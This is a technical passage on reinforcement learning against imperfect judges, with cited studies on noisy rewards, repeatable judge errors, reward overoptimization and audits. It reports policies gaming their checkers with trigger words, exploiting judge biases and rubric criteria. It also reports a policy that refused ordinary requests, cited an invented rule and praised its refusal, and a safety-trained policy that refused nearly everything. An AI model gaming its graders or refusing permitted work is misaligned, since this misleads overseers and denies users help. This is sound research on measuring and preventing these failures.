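Expected reward rises with $g$ exactly when TPR exceeds FPR. A judge that passes 55% of good outputs and 45% of bad ones is wrong 45% of the time, but without a KL penalty, expected reward is highest when every output is good.

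Random errors lower the maximum average reward. A policy that writes only good outputs receives an average reward equal to the judge's true positive rate (TPR) instead of 1, so a policy whose reward levels off at 0.90 may already be perfect.

With a KL penalty, random errors also move the optimum. They shrink the gap between the average rewards of good and bad outputs from 1 to TPR − FPR, which strengthens the penalty as much as dividing $\beta$ by TPR − FPR would. Suppose 20% of the starting model's outputs are good and $\beta$ is 0.1. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, about 0.08% of the optimal policy's outputs are bad. If the two rates differ by only 30 percentage points, about 17% are bad.

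Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how GRPO behaves with such a judge. They sort outputs into good and bad and follow the probability $p$ of a bad one. In the simplest version of their model, $p$ changes at the rate

$$-\eta\, \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign depends only on TPR − FPR, a quantity known as Youden's index. If it is positive, bad outputs die out. If it is zero, the average update does nothing, and if it is negative, bad outputs take over.

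They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems without a KL penalty. Unit tests checked each program, and the training code then flipped the results at random. The table shows the share of new problems solved on the first attempt after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| TPR − FPR | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
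|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The experiment clearly shows the predicted switch from learning to unlearning. It gives weaker support to the claim that noise changes only the speed of learning, because training stopped before the noisy runs could catch up. Responses that exceeded the length limit also received no reward, and these extra false negatives may have made the negative case worse than intended.

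The two runs with an index of 0.3 ended at different scores. Rad and colleagues' equation for the rate of change explains this better than their formula for late training, which they connect it to. By the late-training formula, the judge with no false negatives should have done better, but it did worse. At a starting success rate of 12.8%, $\sigma(p)$ is about 0.19 for the judge with no false positives and 0.44 for the other, so the rate equation predicts that training starts more than twice as fast with the judge that has no false positives.

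Training also tolerated considerable random noise in other experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks and found average scores within one percentage point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%. Their confidence intervals include larger losses.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, shows that the tolerance varies between models. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although Youden's index was still 0.4. In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.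 The penalty's effect on the optimum may explain part of that loss.

The main assumption in Rad and colleagues' analysis is that the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is good or bad. Every bad output then has the same chance of passing, so the policy gains nothing by choosing one kind of bad output over another.

### Repeatable errors

Most classifier judges violate this assumption. A judge that computes its verdict from logits gives the same text the same verdict every time, and a judge that samples its verdict may still be wrong about the same kinds of text. A bad output that always passes has a reward of 1, the same as an excellent answer, so it belongs to the best set, and extra votes from the same judge do not remove it.

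Suppose the errors of the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% are now repeatable. If 200 of 1,000 samples from the starting model are good, the judge passes 180 of them and 40 of the 800 bad ones. The filtered model keeps these passing outputs in their starting proportions, so 18% of its outputs (40 in 220) are bad. If only 20 of the 1,000 samples are good, the judge passes 18 good outputs and 49 bad ones, so 73% of the filtered model's outputs are bad.

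The penalised optimum is very close to the filtered model. The last column of the table gives the pass rate from Dymetman's formula with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Good outputs at the start | Outputs that pass at the start | Bad outputs among passes | Failure rate at the penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 20% | 22% | 18% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% | 0.06% |

In the 20% case, the surrogate gap is about 0.0002, while bad outputs that pass are more than 1,000 times as common as outputs that fail. Lowering $\beta$ could remove at most the 0.02% of outputs that fail. Halving the false positive rate would cut the bad share from 18% to 10%, and getting it below 1% would take a false positive rate of about 0.2%.

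The same two error rates lead to 0.08% bad outputs if the errors are random and 18% if they are repeatable. A test that measures only how often the judge is wrong can't distinguish these cases.

The filtered model is also a fairly favourable outcome. Without a KL penalty, a policy that writes only bad outputs that pass the judge is equally optimal, and the result depends on which outputs gain a lead in probability during training.

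Repeatable false negatives are usually less harmful, since the policy can learn to write good outputs that pass. They matter more if the judge rejects every good answer to a prompt, because then only bad answers can earn a reward.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added controlled errors to a program that checks arithmetic answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums with several decimal numbers. With a correct checker, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

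Random errors and repeatable false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

Repeatable false positives did more damage. In one setting, the checker also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every output passed, so the reward no longer separated right answers from wrong ones and progress stopped.

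In other runs, the checker accepted anything that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for the correct checker. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly kept their normal reasoning, while those that learned to write "python" produced code-like text followed by an invented result.

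The collapse with "python" also shows the limits of Youden's index. This checker never rejected a correct answer, so its true positive rate was 1 and the index could not be negative. Rad and colleagues' two-class model therefore predicts no decline, but accuracy fell almost to zero.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that outputs containing a trigger, such as a particular word, would have under a correct checker. Common triggers tended to cause collapse when this average was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average usually faded away.

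Training ended worse with a checker that had a lower error rate at the start. This checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, so it accepted fewer answers than a checker that allowed the same margin on both sides. The worse result may be because the one-sided margin pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

Using the correct checker at every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

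These experiments used artificial errors on one kind of task, and some natural errors do less harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. Errors in reference answers can do more harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that real annotation errors are often systematic. Gupta and Joshi report that in that paper's experiments, replacing correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

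### Judge scores and independent scores during training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies this problem using a "gold" judge that stands in for human preferences and supplies the labels used to train other judges. A policy then trains against one of those judges, while the gold judge also scores its outputs. The training judge's score keeps rising, but the gold judge's score eventually falls.

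In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its ratings, then trained three different policies with GRPO, using the Qwen3 judges' expected ratings as the reward.

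When the training judge gave a rating without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum rating of 9 on test prompts. The surrogate's shortfall had almost disappeared, yet by the end the gold judge's ratings had fallen well below their peak. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict the problem. When also given a list of criteria, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with the gold judge, but policies trained against it still got worse according to the gold judge's ratings. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring had a lower agreement score, 85.9, but policies trained against it earned high ratings from the gold judge.

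Those high ratings were misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule and praised its own refusal. The gold judge rated these answers highly, even after changes to its instructions. On a separate benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both judges missed the problem, although neither had taken a direct part in training the policy.

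*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training judges with a panel of stronger models on medical and scientific questions. Gains under weak judges did not carry over to the panel. Gupta and Joshi report that during training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge reduced this problem, but training still improved completeness while lowering accuracy, relevance and concision. When other judges compared whole answers without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts.

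A better judge can correct wrong verdicts, but it can't add a requirement that the criteria leave out. An independent assessment therefore has to check both whether the judge applied its criteria correctly and whether the whole answer is good.

The time until a policy exploits a flaw in its judge varies widely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a test system that adds known biases to a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. An independent check early in training could easily miss a flaw that the policy starts exploiting 400 steps later.

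### Training against safety classifiers

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is useful because the Qwen Team tested the trained models with judges other than the one that supplied the safety reward. The earlier figures came from the mode without written reasoning, and the table gives the results, in percent, with reasoning turned on.

| Measure | Before training | Safety reward only | Safety, helpfulness and refusal penalty |
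|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Refusals | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Arena-Hard (general helpfulness) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

As in the other mode, the safety-only policy had almost no surrogate gap but refused nearly everything. If the aim was a safe and useful assistant, the judge was wrong whenever it gave the maximum score to a refusal of a harmless request. Training did not reveal this problem because all the training prompts were harmful.

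General benchmarks barely revealed the problem, since Arena-Hard fell by only two points. Auditors therefore need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The two outside judges differed by 14 points on how safe the model was with the combined reward. Judges have more room to disagree about substantive answers to harmful prompts than about refusals, which are easy to classify as safe. A single outside safety score would have made the result look more precise than it was. The lower GPQA score suggests a small loss in scientific knowledge, which neither safety judge could measure.

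### Setting the judge's weight with trusted labels

If the judge is unreliable, a larger surrogate gap can be better for users. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, choose how much weight to give the judge by using a small set of examples with trusted labels. Their method changes how a system selects outputs and leaves the model's weights alone. It aims to sample from

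$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^a\, e^{b\, r(y)},$$

where $a$ is the weight on the starting model's preferences and $b$ is the weight on the judge's score. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 1/\beta$ gives the tilted distribution. Wang and colleagues choose $a$ and $b$ to maximise the trusted score instead of the judge's score.

They tested the method on multiple-choice science questions with images. They started from LLaVA-1.5-7B and used an artificial judge that picked the correct answer at a rate they controlled. Sampling from the model gave an accuracy of 63.4%, and always taking its most likely answer gave 66.1%. Following only the judge gave the judge's own accuracy, which could be far lower. After calibration on 200 questions, combining the model and the judge generally did better than either alone on the remaining 4,041.

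A version that did not allow a negative $b$ gave the judge less weight as its accuracy fell, and no weight at an accuracy of about 40%, roughly the rate of random guessing. Without that restriction, $b$ became negative for even worse judges, so the system treated the judge's preferred answer as probably wrong. Rad and colleagues' switch to unlearning happens for a related reason. A judge that does worse than chance provides useful information, but ordinary training uses it in the wrong direction.

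Wang and colleagues also combine several judges, and their analysis shows why adding more can help less than expected. If each judge's evidence for the right answer is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, one judge is right 84% of the time, and four independent judges together are right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, four judges are right only 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above 92%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

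In a test on school mathematics problems, four language models scored up to 200 candidate answers, and the system combined their scores using calibrated weights. With candidates from Gemma-3-1B, picking the one with the highest combined score raised average accuracy from 43.7% for ordinary sampling to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the strongest form of best-of-$n$. With candidates from Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, calibration gave 84.3% and best-of-$n$ gave 84.5%.

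This method works best when the judge makes similar errors on the calibration examples and in use, which is plausible when every candidate comes from the same starting model. A policy in training can move towards outputs absent from the calibration examples, so a developer using the same idea to choose $\beta$ needs new trusted labels as training proceeds. Wang and colleagues did not test safety judges or outputs from a policy that had trained against the judge.

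### An audit with three measurements

An auditor can separate the possible causes of a bad result by taking three measurements on the same set of prompts. The set should include prompts not used in training and, for a safety judge, harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse.

The soft-input difference is the judge's score for a soft output minus its score for the same output converted to text. It applies only if training gives the judge soft tokens or other blends. The program converts the output by picking a token at each position the way the deployed system would. With the straight-through estimator, the difference is zero by design, so the auditor should use the token-swap test described earlier instead.

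The search difference is the highest judge score found for a prompt minus the policy's mean score. The search can include stored training samples and new samples from both the starting model and the trained policy. All scores should come from actual text. Because the search may miss the best output, the difference may underestimate the policy's shortfall.

This difference includes both the surrogate gap and any failure of training. For a pass/fail judge with a KL penalty, the auditor can separate them by calculating the optimal policy's failure rate from the starting pass rate. If 22% of the starting model's outputs passed and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy fails 0.02% of the time. If the trained policy fails 4% of the time, nearly all of the shortfall comes from the failure of training.

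The judge-error difference is the judge's verdict minus an independent assessment of the same text. The auditor should count false passes and false failures separately, because they can cancel out in an average. If the scores are graded, the verdict and the independent assessment need to be on the same scale. GRADE tested with the same classifier it used for training, so it did not measure this difference. EntRGi used a separate judge, whose scores fell after too many gradient steps.

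People should read at least some of the outputs, since other models can miss the same errors as the judge. If 36 of 200 randomly chosen outputs that the judge passed are bad, the estimated rate of bad outputs among passes is 18%, with a margin of about 5 percentage points. If none of 300 are bad, the true rate is probably below 1%.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. The study shows how quickly an old error estimate can become useless, although it did not train the policy against the judge.

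| Soft-input difference | Search difference | Judge-error difference | Likely problem and next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Any | Any | Training favours blends, so use actual tokens or a lower Gumbel-softmax temperature |
| Small | Large | Small | The policy misses good outputs, so check the penalty, then improve sampling or training |
| Small | Small | Large | The policy satisfies a flawed judge, so correct the judge or the criteria before training further |
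| Small | Large | Large | Correct the judge first, because raising its score may make outputs worse |
| Small | Small | Small | The judge and the surrogate both work well on these prompts |

The highest-scoring outputs from the search also need an independent assessment, because the judge may overrate them. If they are worse than the policy's ordinary outputs, closing the search difference would make the policy worse.

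### When the surrogate gap matters

For a pass/fail judge with a substantial false positive rate (FPR) on every prompt, the surrogate gap is usually small. If the judge does at least as well as chance, the starting pass rate is at least the FPR, because even bad outputs pass that often. With an FPR of 5% and $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum therefore fails the judge less than 0.09% of the time, however rare good outputs are.

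When a judge is very strict and accurate, the surrogate gap can instead be larger than the judge's error. Suppose a proof checker makes no errors and only one in 100,000 of the starting model's proofs is valid. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy's proofs pass only 18% of the time. The surrogate gap is 0.82 and the judge's error is zero, so a lower $\beta$ is worth trying, along with a better starting model or repeated sampling.

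A strong penalty can have a similar effect even when good outputs are common. With the judge that passes 22% of the starting model's outputs, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the failure rate at the optimum from 0.02% to 32%. Bad outputs still make up 18% of the passes, so failures are then more common than bad outputs that pass.

When the judge gives graded scores, the gap should be compared with the size of the judge's errors. In the earlier example with outputs that score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.30. If the judge's scores are usually within 0.05 of the true quality, most of that gap is quality that users could have had. If the best output leads the next one by only 0.01, the same judge can't reliably rank the two, and there is little reason to weaken the penalty to favour the apparent winner.

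Soft inputs can cause a large loss even if the judge is perfect on text. In the earlier one-token example, the error comes from scores for inputs that are not text.
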